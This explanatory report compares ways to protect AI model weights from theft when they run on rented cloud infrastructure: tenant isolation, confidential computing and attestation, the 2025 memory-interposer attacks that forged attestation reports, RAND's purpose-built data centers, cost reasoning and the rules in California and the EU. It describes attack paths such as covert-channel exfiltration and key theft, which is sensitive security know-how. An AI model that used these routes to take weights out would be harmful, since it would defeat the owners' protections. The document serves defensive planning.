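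A sandboxed kernel is a lighter alternative to a virtual machine. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, intercepts a container's requests to the operating system and handles most of them itself, so a malicious program has fewer ways to attack the server's real kernel. The protection is weaker for AI work because many GPU commands still have to reach NVIDIA's driver in that kernel, whereas a virtual machine with its own GPU can run its own copy of the driver.

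Both options are fairly cheap. A virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and takes longer to start than a container, but the added expense is usually small compared with the price of a GPU.

Tenants still share the hypervisor and the processor, and flaws in either can let one tenant reach another. The Amsterdam researchers used a processor flaw to read a neighboring machine's memory on Google Cloud. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that flaws in virtualization software, GPUs and even cooling systems surface routinely and sometimes let one tenant see into another's environment. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that other GPUs on the same high-speed network may be able to reach a model's weights.

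An ordinary virtual machine doesn't protect Alder from the host, because the hypervisor can read its memory.

### What a dedicated server still shares

On a dedicated server, no other tenant's program runs beside the weights, so none can exploit a flaw in a shared kernel, hypervisor or processor. The weights' owner pays for the server even when it is idle.

The word "dedicated" applies only to the server, though. Several systems around it usually serve other customers too.

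| Still shared | Why the host shares it | What an intruder who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Many servers connect to the same switches | Reach the server, or read any unencrypted traffic |
| Storage | Customers' files sit on common disks | Copy the weights before the server loads them |
| Management controllers' network | Staff need to restart and repair every server | Replace a server's software from below its operating system |
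| Control plane | One system assigns and configures all the servers | Give themselves access to the server or its disks |

The 2026 audit found faults in all four. The host can fix most of these faults with stricter settings and separate networks, but customers usually cannot inspect the result. Frontier labs generally rent a whole cluster, so they share fewer systems with other tenants, but the host still controls the building and the management network.

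A customer who rents "dedicated GPUs" may not get a dedicated server. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe a server in which two switches connect eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. The host can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different tenants, so a customer who rents two may share the server with other tenants.

Weights can also leave a dedicated server through the main network, the management network or covert channels, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* from the policy research institute IAPS. Covert channels carry data by means that nobody built for communication, and they are often slow. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying a model of 70 billion one-byte weights at five kilobits per second would take more than three years. An owner can therefore tolerate a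 small leak of weights, which makes the defense much cheaper, but not a leak of the decryption key, which is much smaller than the weights.

### How the weights get into protected memory

With confidential computing, the host runs a model without being able to read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a general design in 2025. On a server with an NVIDIA GPU, it could work like this for Alder:

1. **Encryption.** Alder encrypts the weights on its own computers and uploads them. The host can copy the file but not read it.
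2. **Measured start-up.** The host starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the hypervisor never has. As the software loads, the hardware records a hash of each part, a short code that changes if the software does.
3. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report of these hashes, and the GPU signs another showing that it is in confidential mode. The virtual machine adds a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this machine can open.
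4. **Key release.** Alder's key service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of the software Alder has approved. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it.
5. **Decryption.** The program inside the virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted connection to the GPU, which blocks the host from reading its memory.

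This could greatly reduce the damage from a stolen control-plane credential. An intruder who took over the control plane could still shut down Alder's model but should not be able to read it. *C8s* (2026) describes a Kubernetes system in which each node is a confidential virtual machine whose report includes the GPU's report. NVIDIA proposes a similar system for owners who want to run proprietary models on customers' computers.

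Accounts differ on whether the GPU encrypts the weights in its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 does not, but that its successor, the B100, does. Yin and Wang write that even the newer B300 relies on access controls instead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. Working access controls should stop a remote intruder whether or not the memory is encrypted. Encryption matters more if someone can physically tap the memory, although this is harder on a data-center GPU, where the memory sits in the same package as the processor.

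Anyone who got into GPU memory would find the weights in large, continuous blocks that the processor reads in a predictable order. *CloakLM* therefore proposes splitting and shuffling the blocks, so that a raw copy would be harder to turn back into a model.

The connections between GPUs are another weak point. The H100 doesn't encrypt them, so NVIDIA's solution was to give one tenant a whole group of connected GPUs, even if that tenant didn't need them all. Newer GPUs encrypt this traffic. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants side by side on a B300 server, and each saw only its own two GPUs. But the host still controls the switches, and a tenant can't verify the software or routing tables that direct its traffic. If the encryption works, misrouted traffic should expose only unreadable data.

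### Who controls the key

Alder could most conveniently keep its decryption key in the host's own key service, which can check attestation reports automatically. But then the host could bypass the rules and use the key itself. Someone who took over Alder's administrator account could also get the key by editing the policy that controls access to it. The Entra ID flaw that Mollema found in 2025 could have given an attacker that kind of access on Azure.

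Alder could instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes the host's control, but Alder must then protect the key and check the reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult to engineer. A third option is to generate the key inside the protected environment and never let it out. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but it is hard on some systems because the protected environment has no permanent storage.

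If Alder finds a flaw in its serving program and installs a new version, it also has to remove the old version from the key service's approved list. Otherwise, an intruder could start the old program, let it pass attestation and exploit the flaw to read the weights. For its riskiest models, an owner could keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Encrypted weights are still worth stealing. A thief can keep the file for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

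### Hostile code inside the protected environment

Attestation identifies the running program but does not show that it is safe. An intruder who takes over that program, as happened at NEAR AI, can read whatever it decrypts.

A malicious request might exploit a flaw in how the program reads its input. A code library, or an altered compiler on the computer that built the program, could also compromise it. Suppose Alder had adapted its scan reader from a public model that came with its own Python files. Any hostile code in those files would run inside the protected environment with Alder's approval.

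Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small program that relies on as little outside software as possible. It should work with any model, so that it rarely has to change, and both the owner and the host should be able to inspect its source code. They also suggest reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that it gets an identical program. This would reveal a secret addition by whoever built the official version, but not a flaw in the source code that everyone missed.

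A platform that runs customers' code would also need a separate protected environment for each tenant. If Birch's chatbot ran in the same environment as Alder's scan reader, confidential computing would not protect either from the other.

### What confidential computing costs

Three sets of tests in 2026 measured the slowdown on NVIDIA hardware. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200 GPUs, and Yin and Wang mainly used B300s. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a single H100, an older GPU, from Google Cloud.

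| Hardware and test | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| B200, answering requests with tuned software | About 1 to 3 percent slower |
| B200, answering requests with standard software | 30 to 40 percent slower |
| B200, training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13 percent slower |
| B300, light traffic | 1 percent less text per second |
| B300, heavy traffic with standard settings | 13 to 28 percent less text per second |
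| H100 on Google Cloud | Ordinary mode handled 11.5 to 21 percent more work |

The GPU calculates almost as fast as before, with large matrix multiplications on the B300 running at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The delay comes from communication between the virtual machine and the GPU, which is now encrypted. On the B200, the time to send the GPU one command rose from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, and serving software may send well over a hundred commands for each step of generating a reply.

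Software can avoid much of this slowdown by sending commands in bulk. In a simulated step with 181 commands, confidential mode took 2.4 times as long as ordinary mode when the program sent them separately, but only 4 percent longer when it bundled them. On the B300, turning off one scheduling option recovered 57 percent of the lost speed for one model.

Load time can be a bigger problem for platforms that load models on demand. In Yin and Wang's tests, standard software took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model in confidential mode. Their custom loader took 8.4 seconds at best.

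The lowest figures come from employees of two companies that sell confidential computing and so have an interest in low figures. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Asad and Grunseid did compare the two modes on the same server, changing only the confidential settings. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, so the small differences they report are less reliable than the large ones.

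Wang and colleagues at Anonym, a Mozilla subsidiary, advise companies with a similar H100 setup to reserve 15 to 25 percent extra capacity at first. They tested Google's service much as a customer would rent it, but without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. The larger model they tested reached its maximum load earlier in confidential mode, so a company that tested only with light traffic might buy too few GPUs. For an owner without a specialist team, their estimate is probably a better guide than the 1 to 3 percent that Asad and Grunseid achieved after tuning.

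### The 2025 attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on the processors that confidential computing depends on. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5. All three used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket. The parts for the TEE.fail device cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

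When Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory, identical data in the same location produces identical encrypted data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this makes it possible to protect terabytes of memory. But it also let the TEE.fail researchers build a dictionary of encrypted values whose contents they could predict. By recognizing those values when they appeared again, the researchers recovered secret keys, including some that processors use to sign attestation reports.

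Someone with a signing key can forge an attestation report. A dishonest host could use a forged report to present an ordinary machine to Alder's key service as a confidential one with all the approved hashes. The service would send the decryption key, and the host could decrypt its copy of the weights without having to extract a terabyte through the memory socket. The researchers also used stolen signing keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI workloads without its protection.

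Intel (2025) responded that its technology is not designed to stop physical attacks of this type. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. The companies had never promised that their products would withstand such attacks, but many customers want confidential computing because they don't trust the host, which has physical access to the hardware.

The attack takes about three minutes and requires control of both the operating system's kernel and the hardware, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Birch could not carry it out from its container, and neither could a foreign hacker who had stolen an administrator's password but could not get into the building. Confidential computing therefore remains useful against other tenants and remote intruders, but it would probably not stop the kind of theft Habryka described, in which a host's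 executives send staff to a server. An owner could make a forged report less useful by accepting reports only from particular machines in a guarded room, but would then have to trust the guards.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a processor that can only run models, with no general commands that an intruder could use to copy the weights. The weights would have their own memory area, and a sealed case would detect tampering and erase the secrets inside. Leading firms estimate that this kind of protection against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop.

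### Who offers it

*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that only Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s for ordinary production use in September 2025. Wang and colleagues tested Google's version in 2026 and note that Google's documentation requires a machine with exactly one H100. That GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory could easily hold Alder's model but not a one-terabyte frontier model.

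Running larger models in confidential mode is technically possible. Asad and Grunseid ran all eight B200s in their server in this mode, and the GPUs had about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. They did not measure models spread across several servers, which they expect to be harder to run this way.

AWS's Nitro System is designed to prevent Amazon's staff from accessing customers' machines, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed that claim. But because Amazon designs the system and runs the data centers, Nitro protects the owner of the weights against a rogue employee more than against Amazon itself.

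Several smaller companies also work on confidential AI, including Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a joint project with Tinfoil's developers to run proprietary models using confidential computing.

Frontier labs have published less about their use of it. The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic is a design guide, and *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that it was published without a working implementation. *OpenPcc* also finds the privacy claims of Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify, because Google has released neither the source code nor the finished program.

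Labs that use several kinds of chip face a further obstacle, because some of those chips may not support confidential computing. Google's AI chips, TPUs, did not yet support it, according to elsiejang1's newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs as well as on chips from NVIDIA and Amazon, so encrypting the weights on NVIDIA's GPUs would not protect the copies on TPUs. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services based on confidential computing by mid-2027.

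### A data center built around the weights

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, rather than adding protections to an ordinary cloud. The facilities would meet SL5, the security level meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. An owner would not share the facility's systems with strangers, as cloud tenants do.

RAND divides the facility into strictly separated parts that communicate through data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. A diode can enforce this physically, for example with a light source at one end of a fiber and only a sensor at the other, so someone who took over the computers at both ends still couldn't send anything back through it.

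A diode leading into the area with the weights cannot carry the weights out. But the model's replies need an outward link, and a thief might try to hide weights in that traffic. RAND therefore also calls for formally verified protocols between the parts. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system follows its specification, such as a rule about which messages may cross a boundary. It does not help if the specification permits something dangerous. To keep the proofs manageable, RAND wants components with as few features as possible.

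Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a consultant, addressed the same problem in a March 2026 talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026). They started with the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every step and feature the data center could do without. The resulting facility has custom equipment, fixed software, no ordinary networking, strict limits on what people can bring in, and very few staff on site. It is available only intermittently, and users must tolerate delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

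Fixed software closes off the update system that an intruder might use to install new code, but it also has a security drawback, because flaws are harder to repair after the facility opens. To address this, RAND proposes using small, verified components that should contain fewer flaws to begin with.

RAND says such facilities can be built today with proven technologies. This may be consistent with the estimate of up to four years for tamper-resistant processors, because those processors would have to resist tampering in someone else's building, while RAND's design can rely partly on keeping people away from the hardware. The design still needs testing, and RAND recommends that companies and governments begin detailed plans and prototypes. Owners would also have to commit early, which is one reason the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues focuses on requirements that take a long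 time to meet.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab could not easily run a public chatbot from one, because users expect immediate answers and the lab needs to change its software often.

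## Choosing a host for weights of different value

The right host depends on what kind of weights an owner has and what the owner would lose in a break-in, which could be almost nothing or its whole business.

### Four kinds of weights

Openly published weights don't need protection from theft, because anyone may download them. The company running the model still has to protect its users' prompts and keep intruders from altering the model or its replies. Even a service that runs only public models can expose its users' data, as the GPU cloud testers found. A shared platform is reasonable for such a model if each tenant has its own virtual machine. The company can also check that the files it loads have the same hashes as the published ones, which takes almost no effort.

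A company's fine-tuned adapter is so small that limits on outgoing traffic do little to prevent theft, so the owner needs to keep intruders from reading the file at all. Training another adapter is usually cheap, but the private training data may be worth more than the adapter. Models sometimes memorize passages from their training text, so someone who steals an adapter trained on medical notes could recover some of those notes. A shared cloud can provide enough protection if the adapter runs in its own virtual machine, under an identity that can't read any other model. The identity that Unit 42 exploited on Vertex AI could read other models. Confidential computing is worth adding if the training data is sensitive.

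A company's own proprietary model, such as Alder's hospital-scan reader, needs secrecy and integrity. A competitor with a copy could sell the same service, and an intruder who altered the model could harm patients. For this kind of model, the evidence supports a dedicated server from a host that resets its machines between customers and keeps customers' networks apart. A confidential virtual machine on one of the largest clouds is a good alternative, and it also keeps out an attacker who has taken over the host's control plane.

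The most serious risk if a frontier model is stolen is misuse, because the thief could run it without safeguards. Labs usually choose whole bare-metal clusters, which is sensible provided they also use few hosts, strictly limit outgoing data, and use confidential computing on chips that support it. These measures would still not reliably stop a leading state or a dishonest host. For the most dangerous models, the evidence supports using a purpose-built facility like the one RAND has designed.

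### What a dedicated server is worth

Suppose Alder has a 3 percent chance each year of losing its weights on a shared platform, and a dedicated server would cut this to 0.5 percent. If the loss would cost Alder $5 million, the move is worth at most

(0.03 − 0.005) × $5 million = $125,000 a year.

For weights valued at $5 billion, the same reduction is worth $125 million a year. All these figures are illustrative.

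The price of a server depends on how much computing it does, not on the value of the model. If a dedicated server cost Alder an extra $50,000 a year, it would pay for itself with any model worth more than $2 million. The extra cost is lowest for a busy model, which would fill a whole server anyway. If hospitals send scans for only a few hours a day, Alder pays for the idle time.

The value in this calculation should be what Alder would lose, which can differ greatly from what it spent on training. After a theft, Alder would still have its model and probably most of its customers. But a dedicated server also makes tampering and leaks of patient data less likely, so Alder should count the losses from those too.

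The result depends heavily on the two probabilities, which nobody has measured. If the yearly risk on the shared platform were 0.6 percent instead of 3 percent, the move would be worth only $5,000. Alder can accept this uncertainty because a wrong guess would mostly hurt Alder itself.

### Why the calculation fails for frontier weights

The $125 million figure covers only the owner's loss. If criminals used a stolen frontier model to attack a power grid, most of the victims would be unconnected to the lab. Suppose a theft also had a 10 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage to other people. The expected loss from a theft would rise from $5 billion to $55 billion, and the same reduction in risk would be worth $1.375 billion a year. A lab that considered only its own loss would spend too little by a factor of eleven.

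The loss is also permanent, because a lab could not undo a theft by training a new model. Multiplying a loss by its yearly chance works best for losses that a company can absorb and recover from, as Alder could by training a replacement model.

Finally, the calculation lacks a reliable probability of theft. According to *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, US Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI asking for data on all known attempts to steal their weights. The report describes theft of complete weights as fairly rare but gives no figures. If the yearly chance could be anywhere between 0.1 and 10 percent, the result could vary a hundredfold.

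A lab can instead decide which attackers it must be able to stop, then use only hosts that help it meet that standard. RAND defines its security levels by which attackers a lab can stop.

### The case for a large shared cloud

An owner who leaves a large cloud to avoid other tenants may end up less safe. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have specialist security teams and systems for repairing thousands of machines at once, while a small company running its own servers might have one busy engineer to do this work.

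The audit of GPU clouds partly supports this argument. Azure kept its software more up to date than a low-rated GPU cloud, though Azure's GPU driver was also old. Nanos and colleagues also report that the largest clouds and Oracle publish rules protecting researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and that Microsoft and Google pay top rewards of more than $100,000. Most GPU clouds offer researchers only a contact address.

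A large cloud's failures may be rarer, but one of them can expose a huge number of customers, including those on dedicated servers. The flaw that Mollema found in Microsoft's identity system, for example, could have given an attacker access to almost any customer's directory, whereas a mistake by one small company usually affects only that company and its users.

The evidence against self-hosting looks strong. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where programs accept requests) exposed on the internet. Only 2 percent, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which checks credentials before accepting a web request.

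The 98 percent figure covers only servers that an internet scan can find, so it isn't the share of all self-hosted AI servers that are unprotected. The scan misses the best-protected servers, which their owners keep on private networks. Some of the exposed endpoints may belong to hobbyists running public models. An open endpoint also usually lets strangers use a model rather than copy its weights. Mysterium sells a product for protecting internet connections, so it benefits from alarming results.

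Renting from a cloud doesn't prevent this mistake either. A company that rents a virtual machine still has to configure the software on it, and the Modal customer whose app OpenAI's agents took over had left that app open to the internet. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for managed services, where the provider sets up the login, than for large clouds in general.

For public models and most adapters, a large shared cloud is probably the safest choice that a small company can afford. The case for sharing is weaker for Alder's proprietary model, because Alder can rent a dedicated server or a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud. Some smaller hosts, such as CoreWeave, also separate customers well. Self-hosting makes most sense for an owner that must prevent the host from accessing its weights and can pay for its own security staff.

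### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duty concerning weights applies only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they secure "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

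This wording covers tampering as well as theft. It also avoids the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky about who counts as an insider, since a host's technician must be either internal or external. But the law does not set a level of security, so a developer could probably write that it does not try to stop such a technician and still comply. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

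The law does not define "unreleased". The word probably covers Claude's weights because they have never been public, even though anyone can pay to use Claude. A developer could argue that it covers only models that are not yet on sale.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law's provision on theft covers stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". A lab that found someone had secretly copied its best model might therefore not have to report it, which helps explain why no one can estimate how often such thefts happen.

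Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is small compared with the $125 million a year in the example, though a developer would also have to consider its reputation.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations the state published in November 2026 for state-set baseline standards, mandatory outside testing and broader incident reporting. It also announces a proposed power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in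 an emergency. A developer could not carry out such an order on a stolen copy, so this power would depend on keeping the weights secure.

### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's AI Act places security duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance by other means.

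The security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more specific than California's law. Each signatory must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups of about ten experienced people with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group is close to RAND's SL3. The Code defines insiders by their access to "sensitive organisational resources" rather than by their employer, so a host's technician could qualify. It doesn't explicitly mention states, so a signatory must include them only if it expects them to attack.

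For unreleased weights, the Code lists measures that signatories must adopt or replace with something that achieves the same purpose:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing "as appropriate"
- limits on who can enter the data center, and regular inspections for unauthorized people or devices
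- limits on the rate at which data can leave through software with access to the weights
- a review at least every six months of which people and programs have that access

A signatory must report stolen weights to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of the theft or having good reason to suspect it, even if nobody has been hurt.

The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are publicly available. This makes sense if the only concern is danger to the public, because a thief could download something better. But the exemption does not help a company that would lose money from the theft. As open models improve, older proprietary models will become exempt.

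Neither California's law nor the EU Code directly regulates a company for hosting someone else's weights. A business that only rents out machines is not a developer under California's law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train models, but the frameworks California requires cover only a developer's own models, so Microsoft's framework would not cover Claude on Microsoft's servers. The commitments the three companies made by signing the EU Code are likewise limited to their own models.

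The EU Code still affects hosts indirectly. Anthropic cannot restrict entry to Amazon's data centers or keep an accurate register of copies there without Amazon's help, so it has to secure that help by contract. Neither text applies to Alder's scan reader, because it is too small and too specialized.

### Questions for a host

A host's obligations are mostly set by its contracts rather than by law, so an owner of model weights has to investigate potential hosts itself. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* calls for developers to carry out a due diligence assessment of any outside provider they choose.

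An owner can check the software on a rented machine with a free program from SemiAnalysis, which takes a few minutes to compare it with the oldest versions that have no known serious flaws. The program examines only what a customer can see, so it will not show who holds the host's master keys or what happened to the server before the customer rented it. The owner can ask the host about these things before signing, as Nanos and colleagues did.

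| Question for the host | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| What separates us from other tenants if someone escapes a container? | Testers escaped containers at several GPU clouds, and only virtual machines confined them. |
| Can any tenant reach the management network or a network card's own processor? | The audit found management networks open to tenants, and at least one server with a path to the card. |
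| What do you erase and reinstall before giving us a server? | One GPU cloud passed machines between tenants without setting them up afresh. |
| What could an intruder open with one stolen credential? | At one GPU cloud, a single key opened every server in a cluster. |
| Can other customers download or replace our container images? | Hugging Face's shared registry did not limit customers to their own images in 2024. |
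| Where does your software put our model when we upload it? | Google's library could send a model to a storage bucket that an attacker had claimed. |
| How quickly do you install urgent patches, and does NVIDIA warn you about flaws before it publishes them? | One cluster ran software at least two years old. The audit advises GPU clouds to join NVIDIA's early-warning program. |
| Can your staff read our logs without our permission? | The audit lists this among the common design faults it found. |
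| How do you check that replies go to the right customer? | Cloudflare did not test for this, and leaked customers' text. |
| Whose machines do you rent, and who else uses them? | An inference provider's users depended on a GPU cloud that failed to separate its tenants. |
| Who responds to a serious alert on a Saturday, and how soon will you tell us? | Most of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened over a weekend. |
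| Who tests the isolation between your customers, and may we read the results? | Most GPU clouds offer outsiders no reward for reporting flaws. |
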